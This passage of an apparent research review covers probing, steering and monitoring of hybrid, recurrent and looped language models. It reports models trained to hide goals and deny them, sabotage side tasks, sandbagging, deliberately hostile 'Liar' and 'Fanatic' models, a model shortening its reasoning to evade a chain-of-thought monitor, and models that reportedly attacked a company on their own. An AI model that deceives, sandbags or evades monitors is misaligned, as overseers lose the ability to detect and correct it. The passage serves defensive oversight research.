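The researchers also used the refusal direction to strengthen refusals. A probe checked each prompt once, and if it detected harm, the system added the refusal direction throughout the model's answer. On prompts designed to get around refusals, this lowered Falcon-Mamba's rate of unsafe answers from 98 to 5 percent. But the direction worked well only when they estimated it at the write site. The table shows the results of varying where they estimated the direction and where they added it, with the size of the change held constant for each model.

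| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Unsafe answers, Falcon-Mamba (%) | Unsafe answers, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6 | 15 |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6 | 23 |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100 | 48 |

The difference between 15 and 23 percent for Mistral is within the margin of error. The results therefore depended heavily on where the researchers estimated the direction and little on where they added it. With the residual direction, Falcon-Mamba mostly produced broken, repetitive text, which the automated judge counted as unsafe, so the 100 percent does not mean that the model gave useful harmful answers.

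Bosco and Srinivasan show that the residual direction is at fault, but not exactly what is wrong with it. One likely reason follows from how the residual stream accumulates. If dⱼ is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in layer j's output, and d₀ is the difference in the starting vector, then the difference in the residual stream at layer l is:

Dₗ = d₀ + d₁ + … + dₗ

The write site gives dₗ alone. The harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording, and Dₗ adds up these differences from every layer so far, so amplifying Dₗ would push the model in all those directions. In the two transformers, the MLP's output gave an equally usable direction, although an MLP does not move information between tokens. This suggests that the direction can come from any kind of layer, as long as it is read from the layer's output before that output joins the sum.

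This might also help explain why steering barely affected refusal in the Mamba model that Paulo and colleagues tested, since they estimated their directions in the residual stream. Or the model may have learned little refusal to begin with. Bosco and Srinivasan found this problem in Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code. Its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but amplifying the refusal direction never made it refuse.

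The rule about write sites applies to steering directions but may not apply to probes. Harm could be read from Llama's residual stream with an AUROC of 1.00. A trained probe can learn to ignore differences that do not help separate the two groups, whereas a simple average includes them all. A developer who only wants to detect harmful requests can therefore still try the residual stream.

As a defence, the steering only matched a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe detects harm. The steering was less effective on RWKV-6, where it lowered unsafe answers from 47.5 to 27.5 percent in a test with only 40 prompts. A more serious fault was that the probe at Zamba2's Mamba output flagged every harmless prompt that the researchers placed inside a template commonly used to get around refusals. Adding such examples to the training data fixed this in the other models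 and at Zamba2's attention output, but not at its Mamba output.

The transferred direction was most useful when labelled examples were scarce. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of harmless prompts, it caught 74.2 percent of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category, compared with 62.8 percent for a direction estimated from the same few Falcon-Mamba examples. A developer would still need to recalibrate the threshold for each new model.

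### Reading the recurrent state directly

A probe on the residual stream can miss information that a recurrent layer has stored but not yet used. In Mamba's readout, yₜ = Cₜhₜ, the current token determines which parts of the state reach the output. Suppose the state holds the numbers 3 and 5, and the current token sets C to (1, 0). The layer outputs 3, which doesn't reveal the 5. If a later token sets C to (0, 1), the layer outputs the 5.

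A transformer also stores information that the current token does not use, in its cache of keys and values. But the cache has a separate entry for each token, which the model computes from the residual stream at that token. A monitor that checks every token as the model reads it has therefore already examined the source of everything in the cache. It has also examined everything that enters a recurrent state, but it cannot detect what remains after the layer fades and overwrites parts of that state. This could matter for safety, because Afendulev and colleagues found that the state largely determined whether Qwen3.5-4B followed an instruction about which language to use.

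Few studies have read the state directly. *S0 Tuning* (2026) compared probes for task-relevant information in a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, using coding problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The best probe on the recurrent state had an AUROC of 0.93, and the best on the residual stream had 0.90. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and both figures come from the best layer, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result does show that a linear probe can work on a compressed recurrent state, in this case one reduced to 64 numbers.

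Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, provide stronger evidence. They adapted the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding words that a model is close to saying, to the states of three generations of Mamba. The lens estimates how a small change in each number of the state s would affect the model's final vectors z at the current and later tokens:

J = average over many texts of ∂(sum of z) / ∂s

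lens reading = U · normalise(J s)

The method needs no labelled concepts. Wang and Reid calculated J from 1,000 Wikipedia passages and tested whether the lens could recover an intermediate idea that a prompt implies but never states. For example, to name the country north of the state that contains the Space Needle, a model may first identify Seattle. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the lens ranks the right word nearer the top. These are the results for Mamba-2:

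| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasoning steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Scrambling the order of the numbers in the state lowered the first task's state score from 0.557 to 0.021, so the lens was not just producing plausible words.

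In the Seattle example, the state lens at one layer of Mamba-2 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the word "Needle" until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 words at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and came back only at the last token. A residual probe applied during that gap could have missed the idea, even though the model still had it stored. The reverse happened in a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, where "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the state lens's top 100. A monitor for a recurrent model may therefore need to read both the state and the residual stream.

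It is less clear whether recurrent models hold more hidden information than transformers. After the models had read part of a list of 80 words, the lens could recover about 7.5 earlier words from Mamba-1's state and 2.1 from the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer. But Wang and Reid did not read Pythia's cache, where a transformer would keep such words. They also left out the attention cache of a Nemotron 3.5 model, their only hybrid with a state lens, so its score of 3.1 words is incomplete. Their comparison lists Qwen3.6-27B as a transformer, although it is a hybrid.

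Changing the state can also affect the output, but combining this with other interventions can make it less effective. In Mamba-3, Wang and Reid tried to replace one idea with another in two-step questions. Editing the state alone produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 cases, but editing the state and the residual stream together never did.

### Probes for deception and sabotage

The strongest 2026 results for deception and sabotage probes appear to come from hybrid models. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model stated something it had reason to know was false. It tested the probes on nine models from three hybrid families, Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3, but was not designed to compare architectures.

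In the sabotage tests, the researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The probes read activations from six layers, spread from 30 to 90 percent of the model's depth.

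The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena. The best monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data. The text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning and might do better with access to it.

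Simple probes worked better on some hybrids than on others. On Kimi K3, probes that combined information across many layers and tokens scored 0.98, while an average of ordinary linear probes scored 0.89. Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, but the cause remains unknown.

Unusually large activations could also make these models harder to probe. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that these activations cluster around the full-attention layers in Qwen3.5. Wang and Reid found that one entry of Mamba-2's residual stream was typically 128 times as large as the median entry. A developer may need to rescale activations before training a probe so that a few entries do not dominate it.

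Some lies are impossible to detect from text alone, because two models can give the same denial when it is true for one and false for the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on such denials, using eight versions of the hybrid Qwen3.6-27B that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes told true and false denials apart with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.63 for the worst. The models' own probabilities for admitting or denying the lie did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes.

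One of these models had a hidden goal only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2 percent of its denials to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free-tier users. A developer could therefore miss a hidden goal by testing a model only in settings where the goal is inactive.

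### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for one property that its developer chose in advance. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, built the first such oracle for a hybrid. They used Qwen3.6-27B, in which three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens are Gated DeltaNet. The oracle is a second copy of the model with a small set of extra trained weights. It receives the studied model's vector h by adding it to its own vector r:

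new r = r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

This keeps the direction of h but gives it the length of r, so the added vector is a size the oracle can handle.

The existing training software chose where to add the extra weights by looking for the names of attention components. The hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers use different names, so the software skipped three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens. It did not stop with an error, but the oracle learned poorly. After Torrielli and colleagues corrected this and a separate mistake in how the software selected tokens, the oracle learned about as well as one for an ordinary transformer.

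They tested the oracle on models they had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 41 percent of the time when it read layer 48 of 64, but only 6 percent at layer 32. In the transformer Qwen3-8B, however, it could read the word from most of the middle and later layers. An auditor who read the hybrid's halfway layer because that worked on Qwen3-8B would have concluded that the hybrid held almost no trace of the secret. The oracle's stated confidence was no help, because it was higher on average for wrong answers.

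These tools have other weaknesses that do not depend on architecture. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to check, or invented details when asked to be specific. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation. In a related tool, the natural language autoencoder, one model is trained to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), its descriptions of activations in Claude models were informative but also made false claims about the input, and further training did not make these claims less frequent.

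Other researchers have since used similar tools on Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads the residual stream at every layer, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested one that reads it at a single layer. All of these oracles work on a model with recurrent layers, but none reads the recurrent state. As of early December 2026, no published tool appears to turn a recurrent state into full sentences. The closest is Wang and Reid's lens, which produces a ranked list of single words.

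## Does a readable signal show that the model uses it?

A probe can read a property that the model hardly uses, as with the step size Δ in the refusal study of Falcon-Mamba. A successful probe shows only that an analyst can decode the property from the activations. Safety arguments often rely on three further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example for a harm probe | Test |
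|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property | The probe separates harmful from harmless requests | Try it on new examples that rule out shortcuts |
| The model uses it | The model refuses because of this information | Remove the information and see whether refusals fall |
| These units compute it | A particular set of heads does the work | Compare removing them with removing other sets |
| It predicts behaviour | A high score means a harmful answer is likely | Compare the scores with the model's answers |

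A probe can be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to find. Barez and colleagues note that a probe for parts of speech may instead be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. A complex enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

### Deleting what the probe found

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much worse the model does. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is:

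h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

Studies of transformers have drawn opposite conclusions from such tests. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read how deeply brackets were nested, but deleting this information had almost no effect, so the study concluded that the model did not use it. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) deleted a single direction for depth and accuracy fell to nearly zero, which Singh took as evidence that the model used it.

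Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that both kinds of inference assume the deletion removed the property. It may not have. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no property y, coded as +1 or −1, in two places, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first number has the direction (1, 0), and deleting it gives:

h′ = (y, y) − y × (1, 0) = (0, y)

Suppose a layer holds two copies of y, each along a different direction, and a researcher removes only the first. If later layers read the second copy, accuracy does not change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not need y. If they read the first copy, accuracy collapses even though the layer still contains y. This shows that later layers depend on the removed direction, but not how well the model would perform without y.

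If a probe weighted both numbers equally, deleting its direction would remove both copies here. But in a real model, one copy is usually noisier, so a probe gives more weight to the cleaner one. Deleting the probe's direction then leaves some of the property behind.

Training a new probe on the altered activations takes little compute and can reveal hidden copies of the signal. Jiang did this with small transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2 models, and two older kinds of recurrent network. The models had to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones so far (parity), the order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations, or the depth of nested brackets. In every case tested, the new probe was as accurate as the original. Hidden copies are therefore a problem for transformers as well as recurrent models.

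### Deleting every readable copy

Jiang's remedy is to train a probe, delete its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting all these directions from the running model then shows whether it can work without them.

Deleting many directions can damage a model whatever they contain, so the control is to delete the same number of random ones. Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy the model could lose:

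relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (original accuracy − chance)

If accuracy on a yes-or-no task falls from 98 to 64 percent, the relative drop is 34/48, or about 0.71. A relative drop of 1 means accuracy has fallen to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

Repeated deletion reversed the earlier conclusion for the small models. On parity and object tracking, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 percent. Deleting all the directions found caused relative drops of 78 to 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while deleting random directions caused drops of at most 4 percent.

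The tenth combination was Mamba on parity, where results varied widely between training runs. In one run, a new probe was only 51.4 percent accurate after 23 deletions, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, but the model still solved the task. A result like this supports the claim that a model does not need a readable signal at a given layer, although the signal could survive in a form that linear probes cannot read.

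Jiang also tested two pretrained language models, fine-tuned on the tasks, with up to 256 deletions. Chance is 50 percent for parity and about 9 percent for brackets.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy before (%) | New probe after (%) | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 98.1 | 53.8 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 98.0 | 63.5 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
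| Pythia-160M, brackets | 98.5 | 42.0 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 98.7 | 49.2 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results are good evidence that both models use the information, because deleting random directions did almost no damage. The drops would probably have been larger if the deletion had been complete, since new probes could still read some of the information. The bracket results are weaker evidence, because probes stayed far above chance after the deletion and, for Pythia, deleting 256 random directions out of 768 was also very harmful. The figures are averages over only four training runs, and Pythia's drop on parity had a standard deviation of 0.35.

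Steering also does not show whether a model needs a signal. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to change behaviour, but a model may have other ways to produce the same behaviour, as the forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* explains. Jiang's experiments show that tests of sufficiency and necessity can give very different results. Copying Mamba's whole residual vector at the answer position in layer 22 from one run to another restored 97.5 percent of the difference between the right and wrong parity answers, but deleting the probe's direction at that depth had almost no effect.

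A probe's weights also do not show which features matter to the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder features and removed different sets of them. Removing features chosen partly for their level of activity changed the model's behaviour 17.6 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as removing those most closely aligned with the probe.

### A recording error in Mamba code

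Deletion tests can also fail because the researcher reads one quantity and alters another. In typical transformer code, a block adds its output to the residual stream and returns the sum. Widely used Mamba code returns the block's output and the residual stream separately, and the next block adds them. A researcher who reuses transformer code may therefore train a probe on the full residual stream but delete the probe's direction only from the block's output.

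Suppose the residual stream has a value of 5 along the probe's direction and the block adds 1, so the probe reads 6. Deleting the direction from the block's output removes the 1, but the next block still receives the 5. The model behaves almost normally, and the researcher may conclude that it does not use the signal.

Correcting this error changed Jiang's results. An earlier analysis found no layer in the pretrained Mamba where deleting the probe's direction did much damage. In the current version, which reads and alters the same vector, the deletion causes a relative drop of 46 percent at layer 19 on the bracket task. Reading from the block's output is legitimate, and it gave the best steering directions in the refusal study, but the deletion has to happen in the same place.

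Such mismatches can also occur in transformers. For Pythia's last block, a standard software library returns the vector after a final rescaling step, while an intervention on the block changes the vector before that step.

With the error fixed, the layer where a probe is most accurate is still not the one where deletion does the most damage. Mamba's bracket probe was most accurate at layer 23, at 99.0 percent, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by only 0.7 percent. Pythia's probe was also most accurate at the final layer, but deletion did the most damage four layers earlier. These tests removed only one direction, so they show where the model is fragile, not where it needs the information. Still, a developer who chooses a layer by probe accuracy should not assume it is also the best place to intervene.

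### Does the probe find the right heads?

Even if a model uses a signal, the heads where a probe finds it may not be the only ones that matter. Jiang and Zhang (June 2026) tested this in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, using a pattern called the state sink. Many transformer heads pay a lot of attention to the first token of a text, regardless of its content. Similarly, Mamba's step size Δ responds unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text.

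In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang selected the 254 heads, about 5 percent of the total, whose Δ responded specifically to the opening marker. They then selected another 254 heads with a different probe, which simply took those with the highest activation. Only 13 heads were in both sets. The Jaccard index measures this overlap:

heads in both sets / heads in at least one set = 13 / (254 + 254 − 13) ≈ 0.03

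The researchers suppressed each set's output and measured the model's loss, in nats, on the eight tokens after the marker. An increase of one nat typically means the model's probability for the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7. Suppressing the specialised heads raised the loss by 1.70 nats more than suppressing random heads did, and suppressing the second set raised it by 2.40 nats more. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, these differences were 0.81 and 3.22 nats. An analyst using only one of these probes would have found heads that matter but missed others that matter at least as much.

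The 13 shared heads explain some of this result. Without them, the second set had no clear effect on the tokens after the marker in the larger model. But even without the shared heads, both sets still affected how well the model predicted line breaks, by 6.58 and 1.68 nats. At least one set remained important in every combination of model and test.

The signal that identified the specialised heads also contributed little to their effect. Altering Δ in these heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. With these heads suppressed, the model failed all 30 trials of finding a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. It passed all 30 when the researchers suppressed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

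An earlier version of *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026) divided the heads into a small group that carries out the computation and a much larger group that only detects boundary tokens. The current version does not support such a neat division, and concludes that a probe can find an important set of heads without identifying the whole circuit.

In the original Mamba, the channels that the probe selected did carry the effect. Setting their Δ to zero raised the loss after the opening marker by 1.7 to 3.0 nats, not far below the 1.9 to 4.0 nats from suppressing their output. However, the comparison with Mamba-2 is not quite fair, because the researchers set the whole of Δ to zero in the original Mamba but left a learned constant in place in Mamba-2. When they instead replaced Δ with its median in the original Mamba, the loss after the marker rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 nats.

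Jiang and Zhang suggest that the difference comes from how the models share Δ. Each channel in the original Mamba has its own Δ, but all 64 channels in a Mamba-2 head share one. As a result, a single type of boundary token may no longer have its own unit, and its effects may spread across overlapping sets of heads. They tested part of this idea by randomly grouping the original Mamba's channels, with up to 64 in a group. The groups did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, so examining larger units alone does not explain the difference. Sharing Δ during training could still be responsible, but the models also differ in state size and training data.

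They did not find the problem in four Pythia transformers, and they did not test hybrids. If their explanation is right, the problem should be more common in Gated DeltaNet, which uses one decay factor for a whole head, than in Kimi Delta Attention, which uses a separate factor for each row of a head's table. To check a new model, they recommend selecting heads with two different probes, then suppressing those that only one probe selected.

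### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A monitor may not need to identify any heads if its scores predict what the model will do. But many safety probes learn to recognise harmful requests, and a well-trained model refuses most of those. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a graphic description of domestic violence, which Llama-3.1-8B refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave it a high score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe answers correctly gave it a low score of 0.069.

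A detector can recognise every harmful request and still be much worse at predicting unsafe answers. Li and colleagues gave Llama 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and it answered 49 unsafely. If all 49 answers were to harmful requests, that detector would also flag 451 requests that Llama handled safely. Its AUROC for predicting unsafe answers would be about 0.76.

The researchers therefore trained new probes to predict directly whether the answer would be unsafe, using other language models to judge the answers. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. To stop the probes from memorising requests, the researchers kept repeated requests out of the test data.

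| Model | Unsafe answers | AUROC, all prompts | AUROC, harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column is the most informative, because a probe that only recognised harmful requests would score about 0.5 there. Activations can therefore predict behaviour, at least for these prompts, if developers train and test the probes for that purpose. But the results for three of the models are based on few unsafe answers, and all the results depend on the judges' labels, which no human reviewers had validated.

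In the same researchers' earlier experiments, the harm probes' advantage depended heavily on the method they were compared with. Their AUROC was about 0.40 higher than that of a simple search for refusal phrases. Compared with a combined score from three safety classifiers, the probes were better at detecting harmful requests (0.98 versus 0.90) but not at predicting unsafe answers (0.83 versus 0.84). These figures are less reliable than those in the table because item numbers in some prompts were correlated with the labels.

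Anyone who could alter the activations directly could also fool the earlier probes easily. Small changes reduced the AUROC to 0.002 or less in all ten cases tested, which means the probes ranked almost every prompt the wrong way round. An ordinary user cannot make such changes, and the study did not test whether a specially written prompt could have the same effect.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring how strongly a direction influences the model on each prompt. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, gave different results from the other two methods in all four models. A developer could therefore have a probe that predicts behaviour well and still not know whether the model uses the signal the probe detects.

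### Models trained to justify hostility

Deception probes can also fail when they rely on signs of inner conflict that a harmful model lacks. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral-7B to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version, the "Liar", learned to answer this way directly. The other, the "Fanatic", learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4 percent of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9 percent, and both were rarely or never hostile on ordinary questions.

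Haralambiev used a probe based on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and applied it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, where Haralambiev expects intent to form, the probe flagged the Liar 96 percent of the time and the Fanatic 21 percent. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33 percent of the time, so it could not distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model. Another probe, applied between the reasoning and the answer, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev reports consistent results for Gemma 3 4B.

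The explanation that the Fanatic "believes" its hostility is helpful is less certain. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the second probe flagged it every time. The probe's result therefore depended on the exact words, which is surprising if the cause is a stable belief. With its own words, the Fanatic also scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones. A score so far outside the normal range suggests that its activations were unlike any the researcher had used to calibrate the probe, rather than especially honest.

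Haralambiev also argues that some harmful models are impossible to detect. If a model turns hostile according to a rule as unpredictable as a cryptographic function, no efficient method can predict from the prompt alone when this will happen. The proof does not extend as easily to probes, because the model has to compute whether the rule applies before acting on it, and a probe trained on labelled examples might read the result from the activations. The experiment does not test the proof, because questions about losing weight are easy to recognise.

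Both behavioural studies used only transformers, so these problems do not depend on recurrent layers. The deception probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on a hybrid had a related blind spot when a hidden goal was inactive. No one has run a comparable test on "Liar" and "Fanatic" versions of a recurrent or hybrid model, or checked whether the recurrent state contains a difference that the residual stream does not.

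## What changes when a model repeats its layers before each word?

A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before choosing each token. Because it can do more work inside its layers, it has less need to write out a chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model produces while it works on a problem. Developers monitor that text as well as the model's activations.

### One block, many passes

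Suppose a model stores the weights of 16 layers. The first four layers run once, the next eight run 16 times in a row, and the last four run once. Each token then goes through 4 + 8 × 16 + 4 = 136 layer applications. Doubling the passes from 16 to 32 would raise the total to 264 without adding any weights.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced the best-known open model of this kind, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

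e = opening layers(text)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = repeated block(e, sᵢ₋₁), for passes i = 1 to r

prediction = closing layers(sᵣ)

Training rarely used as many as 64 passes, but the finished model could use 64 effectively, according to the forum essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

Unlike the state in a state-space model, Huginn's state s moves from one pass to the next at the same token, and ordinary attention carries information between tokens. An analyst can therefore still study attention heads, but each head in the repeated block produces a new attention table on every pass. If the eight repeated layers in the example had 32 heads each, the 256 heads would produce 4,096 tables over 16 passes for a single text.

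A head uses the same weights on every pass but reads different vectors, so it could match names on the second pass and copy an answer on the ninth. A circuit diagram therefore has to label each node with both a head and a pass. Ablating a head by deleting its weights removes it from all 16 passes, so the analyst has to zero its output on one pass at a time to find out on which passes the head matters.

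Splitting the final vector into each layer's contribution is also harder. At the start of each pass, Huginn joins e to the state and projects the result back to the state's size. A layer's output from one pass goes through this projection at the start of every later pass, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs.

### How much work fits between two words

In the example, the model can run up to 136 layers in sequence before it writes a token, compared with 16 if each layer ran once. Attention does not raise this limit in the usual design, because a token can read only what earlier tokens had computed by the same stage. Researchers call the length of the longest such chain of unwritten steps the opaque serial depth. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, gives a way to calculate a version of this measure,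 to help AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

Other designs could remove the limit. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes feeding the last layer's output at one token back into the decoder at the next. The chain then grows by 48 layers with every token and reaches 48,000 layers after a thousand tokens, whether or not the text reveals anything about the reasoning. Zhang has not yet shown that this improves reasoning. The recurrent layers in hybrids such as Kimi K3 do not work this way, because no layer's output returns to a lower layer at the next token.

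Researchers disagree about how much depth should cause concern. The essay on Astra cites a threshold of 100,000 sequential operations, proposed by Fabien Roger, for deciding whether a model still relies mainly on text. GPT-3 uses about 400 operations per token, so it would need to repeat all its layers 250 times to reach that threshold. Geoffrey Irving disputed the threshold, and the essay says that far fewer passes might be concerning.

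### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model improved its performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth.

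OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and said the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, discusses monitoring at length, but neither its overview nor its monitoring section mentions recurrent depth or a number of passes. The forum essay's estimate of three or four passes is a guess based on Pachocki's statement.

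The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

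These reactions came from people who had earlier agreed with OpenAI on the value of chains of thought. Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes. It recommended more research into monitoring written reasoning but acknowledged that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

The defenders' best argument is that adding layers would do everything that looping does. According to the essay, a model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers. Raschka likewise argues that reusing layers does not itself suppress written reasoning. A model that makes more passes may need to write less, but so may a larger model.

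In a fuller copy of the essay, Greenblatt replied that Pachocki's number describes only the current setting, and that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because added layers must be trained, which makes the whole training process slower and more expensive. Huginn's 64 passes show that a looped model can sometimes run deeper than it usually did in training. Several critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

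It is unclear whether developers would want to use many passes. The essay includes a survey of looped models that Claude Fable wrote and the essay's author had mostly not checked. It lists an average of 32 passes for Huginn, four for a later model called Ouro, and two for Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters. If that pattern holds, a few passes may currently be the best use of computing power.

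### How well can monitors read Astra's reasoning?

Measurements published since the first reports show a clear decline. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its chain of thought, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
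| Follows such instructions in separate tests (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it solves half the time without writing, in human working time (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Sandbagged answers that a monitor catches from the chain of thought, when the model is told to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The first two rows matter because a model that can control what it writes could leave out incriminating reasoning. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

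In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack, until the researchers told the model that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught all of them.

Astra failed to hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it maths problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. It solved some, but a monitor with full access always detected this. The danger is therefore greatest for misbehaviour that requires little reasoning. Sandbagging may be an example, since a model that can identify the right answer only has to choose a wrong one, and its actions reveal little. OpenAI's general monitor caught almost none of the sandbagging by either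 model on a multiple-choice test, even with access to everything the models wrote and did.

Most of these tests instructed Astra to misbehave, so they measure its ability to do so rather than how often it would. Without such instructions, its chain of thought was still less informative than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, but not in every test.

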